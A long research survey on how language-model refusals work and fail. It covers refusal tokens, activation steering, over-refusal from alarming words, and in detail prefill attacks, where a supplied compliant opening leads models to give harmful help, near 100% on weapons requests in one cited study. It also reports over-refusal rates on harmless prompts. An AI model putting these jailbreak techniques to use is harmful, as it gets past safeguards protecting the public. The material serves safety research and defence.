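### Refusal tokens and separate thresholds

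A developer can train a model to produce a refusal signal instead of searching for one after training. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) placed a special token at the start of every reply in their training data. One token marked an ordinary answer, and five others each marked a different kind of refusal. The trained model writes one of these tokens first and then usually writes a reply that matches it.

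Because the model assigns the token a probability, the developer can set a threshold for it. Suppose $c$ is the likeliest refusal token for a request $x$, and $\tau(x)$ is the request in its chat template. The software inserts that token when

$$P(c \mid \tau(x)) > T_c$$

and otherwise lets the model answer. Lowering $T_c$ produces more refusals of kind $c$, and raising it produces fewer. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model to make either change.

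Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in this way and tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 it should answer. With no thresholds, it wrongly refused 11.6% of the requests it should have answered. It also refused only 85.2% of requests that treated the model as a person and 85.6% of questions with no determinate answer. Low thresholds for those two kinds raised the rates to 90.1% and 93.6%, while wrong refusals rose only to 11.9%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.935 to 0.946. When the researchers applied the same threshold to a model with a single token for all refusals, its wrong refusals rose from 13.3% to 22.8%.

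The improvement in F1 is small and probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test requests. The gap in wrong refusals is much larger and is better evidence for separate tokens. However, the tokens didn't fully determine the replies. In the model with a single refusal token, about 97% of the replies that began with it were refusals, and about 86% of those that began with the answer token were answers.

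None of the five categories was sexual content, but nothing in the method prevents a developer from adding one. The case for doing so rests on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a request ought to be refused, $C_a$ the cost of wrongly answering it and $C_r$ the cost of wrongly refusing it. Refusing is the better choice when $p\,C_a > (1-p)\,C_r$, which gives a threshold of

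$$T = \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_a}$$

If wrongly answering is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the model should refuse when there is at least a 1% chance that answering would be wrong. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should refuse only when that chance is above 50%. A company might reasonably choose the 1% threshold for sexual material about a real person and the 50% threshold for sexual fiction about adults. A single threshold would be too lax for real people or too strict for fiction.

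This argument depends on predicted refusal rates matching actual ones. Jain and colleagues found an average error of 0.27 between the two, and a simple correction reduced it only to 0.23. A developer would have to find workable thresholds by experiment rather than take them straight from the formula.

Overlapping categories are another obstacle. When the researchers suppressed one refusal token at a time, the model usually stopped refusing that kind of request and kept refusing the others. The exception was requests that treated the model as a person, because many also fitted another category and the model refused them under a different token. Sexual categories would overlap in the same way. An explicit story about a celebrity is both erotica and sexual material about a real person, and if the model labelled it as erotica, a lenient threshold might let it through. A separate check for the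 most serious classes, with a threshold that customers can't adjust, would be safer.

The training data would matter too. Jain and colleagues trained one model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, and it then refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding similar, answerable questions to the training data prevented this. By analogy, a model that learns to refuse erotica would also need examples of medical questions and love scenes that it should answer. Jain and colleagues also note that callers could attack the model by writing the answer token themselves, so a provider would have to prevent that.

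### A threshold for sexual content

The closest test of a separate threshold for sexual content used activations rather than a special token. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) combined a refusal direction with a second direction that detects a category of request. Their software adds the refusal direction only if the request resembles the category closely enough.

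The first test of this method used harmful requests in general. Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model with little safety training, refused 19% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Adding the refusal direction for every request raised these rates to 98% and 92%. When the direction was added only if the condition was met, the model refused 83% of harmful requests and 2.4% of harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues then built separate conditions for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. The sexual content condition had its own threshold in three models. They report that they could make a model refuse one category while still answering others. They could also reduce refusals in a category, although rules with opposite effects weakened each other. Their results for single categories appear only in charts, so the size of the effect on sexual content is hard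 to state exactly.

Their categories also overlapped less than real requests do. A language model wrote the examples by rewriting harmless instructions, and it was instructed to keep each category free of the others. That would rule out a question about painful intercourse, which concerns both health and sex. The published health examples are about digestion and the common cold. The sexual category included both a request for synonyms and a request for an erotic story. A single threshold for all sexual content would tend to treat those two alike, although most developers would want the model to answer the first and many would want it to refuse the second.

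### Words that trigger mistaken refusals

Some refusals seem to come from a single alarming word. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 harmless prompts containing words that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "strangle" a tangle of Christmas lights, and marked the words most likely to cause a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of these prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4%, and DeepSeek-Coder 21.1%. For Qwen2-VL, which also handles images, the paper reports 27.4% in a table and 57.2% in the text.

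To find out which words were responsible, the researchers used attribution methods, which estimate how much each word of a prompt contributed to the output. SHAP, the best of the three methods, identified the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82 on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then tried to weaken the influence of those words by having a language model rephrase the prompt, by reducing the attention that the tested model paid to the words, or by telling the tested model to ignore them. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model answered before and after the first two of these changes.

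| Model | Harmless: before | Harmless: rephrased | Harmless: less attention | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: rephrased | Unsafe: less attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94.0 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.8 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.4 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

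Rephrasing worked best on harmless prompts and increased compliance with unsafe ones by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points. Reducing attention was riskier. On Llama-2-13B, it increased compliance by 9.6 points on harmless prompts but by 15.5 points on unsafe ones, presumably because the same words help the model recognize requests that really are dangerous. Telling the model to ignore a word helped least. The initial compliance rates for unsafe prompts are surprisingly high, given that the four models in the first test refused 81% to 91% of them, so the right-hand side of the table deserves some caution.

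Alarming words can't be the whole cause of refusals, because the same models handled them well in some kinds of prompt. None of the four models in the first test refused any of the 25 requests for a definition or a basic fact, even though one asked about the chemical composition of a nerve agent. Of the prompts that asked the model to play a fictional role, Qwen2-VL refused 57%, DeepSeek-Coder 43%, Llama-3.3 about 9% and DeepSeek-R1 none.

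Joad and colleagues also found signs that mistaken refusals differ internally from justified ones. The direction separating harmless requests the model refused from those it answered was nearly perpendicular to the main refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10. This makes it less likely that over-refusal is a weaker version of the same signal. However, the over-refusal direction was less stable, and some of the checks used only a few dozen mistaken refusals.

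Yuan and colleagues give no separate results for sexual or medical wording, so the following is inference. If sexual words can trigger refusals as "bomb" and "toxic" can, a model will sometimes refuse a patient or a novelist because of their vocabulary. The results for definitions suggest that this is fairly unlikely for a plain medical question. The risk is higher for a love scene or a role-play, because it puts the words in a fictional setting, where two of the four models did badly.

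Rephrasing would also help patients more than novelists. A patient loses nothing if software replaces a slang term with a clinical one, but a novelist may have chosen the slang because a character would use it. Models may also fully comply less often in long drafting sessions. In a second test, with 20 prompts in each of 30 harmless scenarios, DeepSeek-R1's average rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56% as the conversations grew longer.

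### Can one mechanism serve danger and taste?

The evidence suggests that refusing to help build a weapon and refusing to write erotica for an adult would draw on a partly shared component, even though the two refusals serve different purposes. No experiment described here compared the two directly.

Because different kinds of refusal share a component, a refusal learned from one kind of request can carry over to another that the training data missed, and a request that falls between two categories can still activate that component. But sharing also makes refusals hard to adjust separately. Weakening the shared component of an open-weight model to get explicit fiction will probably also make the model more willing to help with crimes. Strengthening it to keep erotica out of a product would probably cause more refusals of harmless questions, as happened when Joad and colleagues added the direction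 for inappropriate topics.

A shared way of declining needn't cause these problems if the model recognises different kinds of request separately and applies a suitable threshold to each. Lee and colleagues' method does this by having several conditions lead to the same refusal direction. Ordinary models already distinguish between categories to some extent. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. The 92% figure covers a dangerous category, not erotica, so it doesn't show how models treat sexual content that is only a matter of taste.

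The same study found that 70% of the reasons models gave for not complying were ethical, and 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. An ethical reason makes sense when someone asks for help with a crime, but it is misleading when a company has simply decided not to offer erotica, because it implies that an adult's lawful request was wrong. If such requests had their own category, a developer could train the model to reply more accurately, saying only that the product doesn't provide this kind of material.

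## Why does a prefilled opening weaken a refusal?

Take an invented example. A model begins 98% of its replies to a certain request with a refusal, and those replies never supply what the user asked for. The other 2% begin differently. In a tenth of these, the model changes course and refuses later in the reply, and in the rest it complies. If $q$ is the chance of opening with a refusal and $r$ is the chance of refusing later when the opening was something else, the model complies with probability

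$$(1-q)(1-r) = 0.02 \times 0.90 = 1.8\%$$

If the caller prefills an opening that agrees to the request, the 98% no longer matters, because the caller has already chosen the opening. Only $r$ still affects the outcome, so the model complies 90% of the time.

Training the model to open with a refusal more often wouldn't reduce compliance after a prefill. If $q$, the chance that the model opens with a refusal, rose from 98% to 99.9%, ordinary compliance would fall from 1.8% to 0.09%, but compliance after a prefill would stay at 90%. If $r$, the chance that it refuses after a compliant opening, rose from 10% to 90% instead, ordinary compliance would fall only to 0.2%, but compliance after a prefill would fall to 10%. A developer who tested the model only through a chat window would prefer the first change because it reduces ordinary compliance more.

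The example simplifies by treating $r$ as fixed. A caller can choose an opening that commits the reply to complying more firmly than the openings the model writes in its own rare lapses, which would make a later refusal less likely. A late refusal also protects less than an early one, because the caller keeps whatever the model wrote before it.

### How far into a reply the training reaches

Qi and colleagues argue that safety fine-tuning does little to raise $r$. The probability of a harmful reply is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so training can bring it close to zero by lowering only the first token's probability. In their extreme example, a model never produces the first token of a harmful answer but would write the rest with certainty if someone supplied that token.

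To find out how closely real models resemble this, they compared each tuned model with its base model at every position of a reply. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at position $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. For a sense of scale, imagine that only two tokens are possible. If the tuned model gives the first of them a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, it is about 0.005.

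Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that had lost its safety training to generate a harmful answer $y$ to each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. Both models received the same answer up to position $k$, and $D_k$ measured how differently they would have continued it. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

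Divergence only measures difference, as the researchers point out, so a high value could mean the tuned model had become less safe. They therefore also tested how the models behaved.

### A base model that starts with a refusal

If safety depends mostly on how a response opens, a base model should look safe when its response is prefilled with the opening of a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this with five openings. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests for which each base model then produced harmful output.

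| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

Starting the Gemma base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" made it about as safe on this test as its tuned version. Neither base model had been trained to refuse, but both had learned from human text that people who write those words rarely go on to give instructions.

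These rates may look somewhat low because GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful. A partly harmful reply therefore counted as safe. The same rule applied to every row, so it can't explain the differences between them.

The experiment shows that training could take a shortcut by teaching the model only a few opening words, because the model can complete the response using its existing knowledge of language. It doesn't show that training takes this shortcut, but the divergence measurements are evidence that it does. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone.

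### Why training might take the shortcut

Qi and colleagues explain why both stages of safety fine-tuning teach a model little about refusing after a harmful opening. In the supervised stage, the model imitates replies written by people, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write after one.

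A second explanation concerns the refusals themselves. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have begun. For a token with probability $p$, the slope of the training loss with respect to the score that the model assigns to that token, before converting scores into probabilities, has size

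$$1 - p$$

If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% and the tenth word 90%, the slope is 0.99 at the first word and 0.10 at the tenth, so training changes the first prediction a lot and the tenth only a little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that the training signal is strong at early positions and decays along the reply.

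The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but they measured lower probabilities. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, the average slope is about half its maximum, which can explain why training favours early tokens but can't easily explain why later ones would hardly change.

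The two explanations also cover different text. Lyu and colleagues describe how little the model learns from the later tokens of a refusal during training, while Qi and colleagues are concerned with the later tokens of a harmful answer, which seldom appear in the training examples. A prefill starts the model partway into a harmful answer, so the scarcity of such examples is probably the more direct cause of the weakened refusal.

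### How success grows with the number of prefilled tokens

Qi and colleagues then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each request, prefilled its reply with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and let it continue.

| Tokens prefilled | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 0 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

Most of the rise comes from the first five tokens, and there is almost no gain beyond twenty. In terms of the invented example, $r$ was at most 58% after five tokens and at most 43% after forty. These are upper limits because the unsuccessful replies include weak or partly harmful ones as well as refusals. The slight fall in the success rate after forty tokens may mean that some answers were nearly finished by then and left the model little to add, though the experiment didn't test this.

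The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety tuning, scored 68.6% on the same requests without a prefill, so a model with no safety wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Comparing it with the prefilled model is loose, because the base model had no harmful text to build on, but it suggests that a short prefill undid most of the tuning's effect.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, six updates to the model's parameters raised harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9% of requests, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. If safety training had affected the whole reply evenly, so few changes concentrated at the start probably wouldn't have removed it. The researchers also trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which made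 prefills much less effective.

### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

A prefilled model might comply because it no longer represents the request internally, or it might still represent the request and comply anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) examines the activations of small open-weight models to distinguish these possibilities. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

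Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation at the last token of a request and scores the request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The harmful requests came from the AdvBench dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The prefill was a short phrase of agreement.

| Model | Refused, no prefill | Refused, with prefill | Mean harm score of requests answered |
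|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

The models had registered the requests they answered as clearly harmful. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmless requests averaged only 0.055.

Kwon acknowledges that one part of this result was inevitable. A language model processes text from left to right, so a prefill, which comes after the request, cannot change the activations computed for the request. The informative part is that the scores were high, which means that a failure to recognise the harm was not why the models complied.

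Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could count an evasive answer as compliance. This probably made little difference. In a manual check of 50 prefilled replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal, and Kwon judged 45 of those to be coherent harmful content.

Recognising that a request is harmful still seems to make the model more likely to refuse, though a strong prefill appears to outweigh this effect. With a weaker, non-committal opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. When one refused request was compared with one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Neither the length of the request nor the number of alarming words predicted the outcome. This is only moderate evidence because the test used just 70 requests.

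### Putting the harm signal back

Kwon next tried to restore refusals while leaving the prefill in place, by adding the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones to the reply's activations. The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100 AdvBench requests, and covered the prefill and the 18 tokens the model wrote after it, 22 tokens in total.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Replies that refused |
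|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First token only | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

When Kwon added the signal over only the first half of the window, it worked as well as over the whole window. Over only the second half, it had almost no effect. In a further test, the first third worked about as well as the first half, so the halfway point isn't a real boundary. The signal had to be added to the prefilled tokens. When Kwon added it only to tokens the model had written, refusals stayed at 3% or below.

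Almost any disturbance to a model's activations could interrupt the text it is continuing and produce a refusal by accident, so these results depend heavily on the controls. In one version of the experiment, Kwon replaced the entire activation at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful requests, and the model refused every time. An average taken from harmless requests had the same effect, so Kwon did not count the result as evidence about harm.

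The harm direction did better against its own control. At the setting Kwon chose for a closer comparison, it restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of equal size restored 14% on average, a difference of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). However, the 24 random directions varied widely, and the most effective restored 60%. On 100 requests not used to compute the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%.

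Kwon got even better results with a richer signal, the average difference between the model's internal state when it was refusing and its state after a prefill. Kwon computed this difference from 260 requests and added it back for 100 others. Adding it over the first half of the reply restored refusals to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On Phi-3-mini, the same procedure restored 69% of refusals.

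### Suppression or ordinary continuation?

A prefill could weaken a refusal by switching off something that safety fine-tuning built, or the model may just be continuing the text it is given, as any language model does. Kwon tested this using attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting the attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. Cutting an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%, and cutting attention to the prefill later in the reply gave 4%.

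Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the same model, which has no safety fine-tuning. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when the early tokens lost access to the prefill, and stayed at 64% in the control. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave almost the same result. This suggests that prefills don't work mainly by disabling a safety mechanism, because they also affect models that don't have one.

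When Kwon cut attention to the prefill, the compliant continuation became less likely. In the safety-tuned model, 24% of the probability it lost went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. So safety fine-tuning does leave the model somewhat inclined to return to refusing, but its tendency to continue the text is stronger as long as it can attend to the prefill.

The model's tendency to continue the text it is given also explains why an agreeable opening alone doesn't produce harmful content. When Kwon opened the reply to a harmful request by agreeing to do something harmless, the model hardly ever refused, but none of its replies contained harmful instructions because it continued the opening's subject as well as its tone.

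These findings are best established for very small models. Kwon ran the full set of interventions only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. On the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the prefill was weaker even before any intervention, with 24% of requests still refused. Cutting attention to the prefill reduced harmful content but didn't increase refusals. The effect of the harm direction also shrank from 50% to 21% when the model generated text with some randomness, as most deployed models do.

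### Is safety only a few tokens deep?

Kwon's results mostly support the claim about "a few tokens", but refine it. "The first half of the response" here means the first 11 tokens of a 22-token window, including the prefill. Qi and colleagues found that attack success rose steeply over the first five prefilled tokens and levelled off by about twenty. The two studies used different models and methods but found the weakness in roughly the same place.

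Restoring the signal at the first token recovered only 9% of refusals, so the decision to refuse can't rest on that token alone. It seems to form over the first few tokens, and the model needs a consistent signal throughout them.

The claim also applies only to the decision to refuse, since a model can still recognize harm far into a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) stopped replies at various points and inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Using the activations at those tokens, a simple classifier could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The classifier did consistently worse when it used the activation at the last token the model had written. A model partway through a harmful answer therefore still has the information it needs to stop, but doesn't normally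 act on it.

Refusal is "shallow" in that it takes place at a few positions in the text, but it draws on many parts of the model. Kwon disabled each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and none of these changes reduced refusals.

A more serious problem for the original claim is that a prefill's position may not explain its effect. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text inserted well into a refusal could also make the rest of the reply harmful. If only depth mattered, a model that had already refused at length should have been safe. Their result suggests that the model follows the direction of the most recent text, wherever it appears in the reply. If so, the start matters mainly because the direction is normally set there, and a caller can set it most easily there.

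Shallowness is not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to assess the user's intent before answering, its divergence from the base model was spread throughout the assessment rather than concentrated in an opening phrase.

### Would the same thing happen with sexual content?

Neither main study provides a direct answer. Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, which has 30 requests in each of 11 categories, including adult content, according to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024). The prefilling results combine all the categories. A success rate of 57% means about 188 of the 330 requests succeeded, which could include all 30 adult requests or none. Even a separate figure for those 30 requests would have a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points.

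AdvBench, which Kwon used, is even less informative. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) describes its roughly 500 instructions as covering profanity, graphic depictions, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime, illegal recommendations and threats. Sexual content isn't on that list, though some may fall under graphic depictions.

There is still good reason to expect the mechanism to apply to sexual content. Kwon's experiments on base models suggest that a prefill works through ordinary continuation, which doesn't depend on the subject. Prefills should work well for fiction, since the first lines of a love scene strongly predict more of the scene. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also argues that different types of harmful output share a mechanism, and its test requests included adult content. Arditi and colleagues largely stopped refusals by removing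 a single direction from the models' activations, and their 100 test requests included a sexual category.

Prefills might even overcome refusals more easily when the request is for erotica. In Kwon's test with the weaker opening, the model refused more often when a probe of its internal state scored the request as more harmful. A request for a story about consenting adults would presumably score lower than a request for help with a crime. This is only a guess, because the probe was sensitive to the style of its training requests. It gave AdvBench requests an average of 0.97 but differently worded unsafe requests only 0.49, and nobody knows how it would score erotica.

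The expectation is weakest for partial refusals. Both studies examined outright refusals, which are clear from the first few words. A model trained to write a suggestive story without the explicit detail, as OpenAI asks, leaves that detail out in the middle of the scene, long after any prefilled opening. Its training must have changed later tokens too, or it would be as likely as a base model to write the explicit passage. Its $r$ could therefore be high even though it almost never opens with a refusal, and a prefill that only agreed to write the story would change little.

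## How often does prefilling defeat refusals in current models?

Most of the experiments that explain why a prefilled opening weakens a refusal used small or old models. The main evidence on newer and larger models is a February 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They tested 50 open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-OSS, Kimi and GLM families.

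The main test mostly used requests about weapons of mass destruction and allowed up to 115 tries per request (23 kinds of prefill in five variants each). A reply counted as a success only if both automated graders found that it gave strong help, so vague answers were failures. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded on six large models.

| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best single kind of prefill, 5 tries | All kinds of prefill, 115 tries |
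|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6 | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 8.9 | 91.6 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning bypassed | 14.5 | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |

With every kind of prefill available, five of the six models gave harmful help on nearly all the requests. The sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking, did so on three quarters of them.

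The column for the best single kind slightly overstates how well an attacker who had to choose beforehand would do, because the researchers picked the best kind for each model after seeing the results. The kind with the highest average across all six models succeeded on 73.7% of requests.

### Asking repeatedly without a prefill

Repeating a request can be enough to get an answer from a model that usually refuses it, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. They split these attempts into 23 sets of five and reported the best set, for comparison with the best single kind of prefill.

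This baseline matters most for interpreting DeepSeek-R1's results. The model gave harmful help on 83% of the requests when asked 115 times without a prefill, so the full collection of prefills added only 16 percentage points. Prefilling clearly had a much larger effect on Kimi-K2-Thinking, raising the share from 9% to 100%.

The baseline also implies that DeepSeek-R1 answered some requests readily and others almost never. If it had the same chance of answering every request, a success rate of 83% after 115 tries would imply a chance of about 1.5% per try, or roughly 7% after five tries. The best set of five tries reached 54%, and picking the best of 23 sets can account for only a few points of that gap.

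GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were more consistent. A further 110 tries raised their success rates by about one point, so they would almost certainly keep refusing a request they had refused five times. With Llama-3.1-405B, however, more tries raised the rate from 23.5% to 67.0%.

Repeated asking probably matters for sexual requests too. In Balestri's test, GPT-4o answered the shortest explicit phrase in 16 of 30 sessions. At that rate, five independent tries would produce at least one answer 98% of the time, so a user wouldn't need a prefill to get past the refusal.

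### Does any friendly opening work?

Prefills expressing generic agreement succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests across the six models in the table, even though a success on any of the five variants was enough. The same models averaged 16.3% over five tries with no prefill. That comparison slightly favours the plain requests, since it uses the best set of five for each model, but generic agreement can't have helped much.

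The three most effective kinds of prefill had average success rates between 67% and 74%. Some other kinds worked well on particular models and badly on the rest. A developer who tested a new model with one stock prefill could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was robust.

These results seem to conflict with Kwon's, in which a short phrase of agreement removed nearly all refusals from several small models. The studies may disagree partly because they defined success differently. Kwon searched replies for stock refusal phrases, whereas Struppek and colleagues required detailed help. A bland opening might stop a model from declining in the usual words without making it write anything useful. The models in the FAR.AI study were also much larger and newer, and several reason before answering. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

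In either case, the low figure for generic agreement counts against a very simple version of the shallow-alignment account, in which replacing the first few tokens with anything compliant would be enough to defeat a refusal. A prefill's effect depends on what it commits the model to writing as well as on where it appears.

### Larger models were no safer

Struppek and colleagues found that larger models did not generally resist prefills better. In the Llama 3.1 family, the success rate with all kinds of prefill was 98.3% for both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter chat models, and 97.2% for the 405-billion-parameter one. In one group of Qwen reasoning models, the rate rose with size, from 69.8% to 84.4%.

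Larger Llama 3.1 models resisted repeated requests better. Over 115 tries without a prefill, the attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 81.0% and then 67.0% as model size increased. Safety tuning was apparently more effective in the larger models, but the improvement didn't extend to prefilled replies. Tests that used only ordinary requests would have missed this weakness.

This pattern doesn't hold in every model family. Among the original Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter version answered more harmful requests without a prefill than the 4-billion one, so size is at best a rough guide to how often a model refuses, even without a prefill.

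### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When an attack succeeded on the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful text typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often refused in its final answer.

The researchers counted these replies as successes. This is reasonable for an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can read everything it writes, and the harmful text was generally well organised. A product that showed only the final answer would have shown users a refusal.

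The result for Qwen3-Next Thinking depends heavily on how strictly successes are counted. Each grader alone gave the most effective kind of prefill a success rate of 88% or more, but the rate fell to 32.4% when both had to agree on the same reply. The graders may well have disagreed about replies that mixed harmful reasoning with a final refusal, though the summary figures can't confirm this. The 32.4% figure is not a firm measure of how well the model resists prefilling.

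In other tests the researchers bypassed the reasoning stage. The next table gives success rates over 115 tries, with and without prefills.

| Model | Reasoning, no prefill | Reasoning, prefills | Bypassed, no prefill | Bypassed, prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83.2 | 99.4 | 14.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 97.8 | 8.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 100 |

Reasoning made GPT-OSS less likely to give harmful help and the other two models more likely to. Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help on 83% of requests when it reasoned and 14% when it didn't. Either the reasoning contained most of the harmful text, or it made a compliant answer more likely. GPT-OSS normally used its reasoning to note briefly that a request was disallowed, and it often did so even after a prefill. When the reasoning stage was bypassed, this check was lost and prefills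 succeeded on every request.

A reasoning stage helps when the model has learned to use it to decide whether to answer. If the model instead works through the subject of a harmful request, the reasoning can itself produce the harmful content.

GPT-OSS was less robust than the 25.1% suggests. A prefill written specifically for this model reached 92.2% with its reasoning still in place. Tailoring also raised the best result on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32.4% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% with a further variation. The researchers report doing little to optimise these prefills, so results from general-purpose prefills are closer to a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

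### How good are the answers?

Struppek and colleagues also measured how prefills affected models' abilities, since a model that stops refusing may still answer badly. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the problems in a mathematics test. When its reasoning was bypassed, almost every kind of prefill lowered that score, usually by between 10 and 54 points. The prefill tailored to GPT-OSS, which left the reasoning in place, lowered it by only 4.8 points. Most kinds of prefill had little or no negative effect on the scores of the two Qwen3-Next models.

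The researchers also compared prefilled models with "uncensored" versions, whose parameters other people had edited to remove refusals. With five tries per request and no prefill, the uncensored version of GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful help on 98.3% of requests, compared with 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. These rates are close to those for all the prefills combined.

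GPT-5.2 then judged which of two successful answers was more detailed. It chose the prefilled answer over the uncensored one in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but chose the uncensored answer in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen models. For some models, prefilling therefore produces a less detailed answer than the model could give.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would have required specialists in dangerous subjects. The researchers assume most were correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. When they inspected some replies by hand, they found a few grading errors in both directions, which didn't appear to change the trends.

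### Do the results apply to sexual requests?

No published study appears to give a success rate for prefilling on sexual requests alone. Struppek and colleagues' second set of requests, StrongREJECT, includes sexual content, but they reported only totals for the whole set. The effect of prefilling on sexual requests must therefore mostly be inferred from its effect on other kinds of harm.

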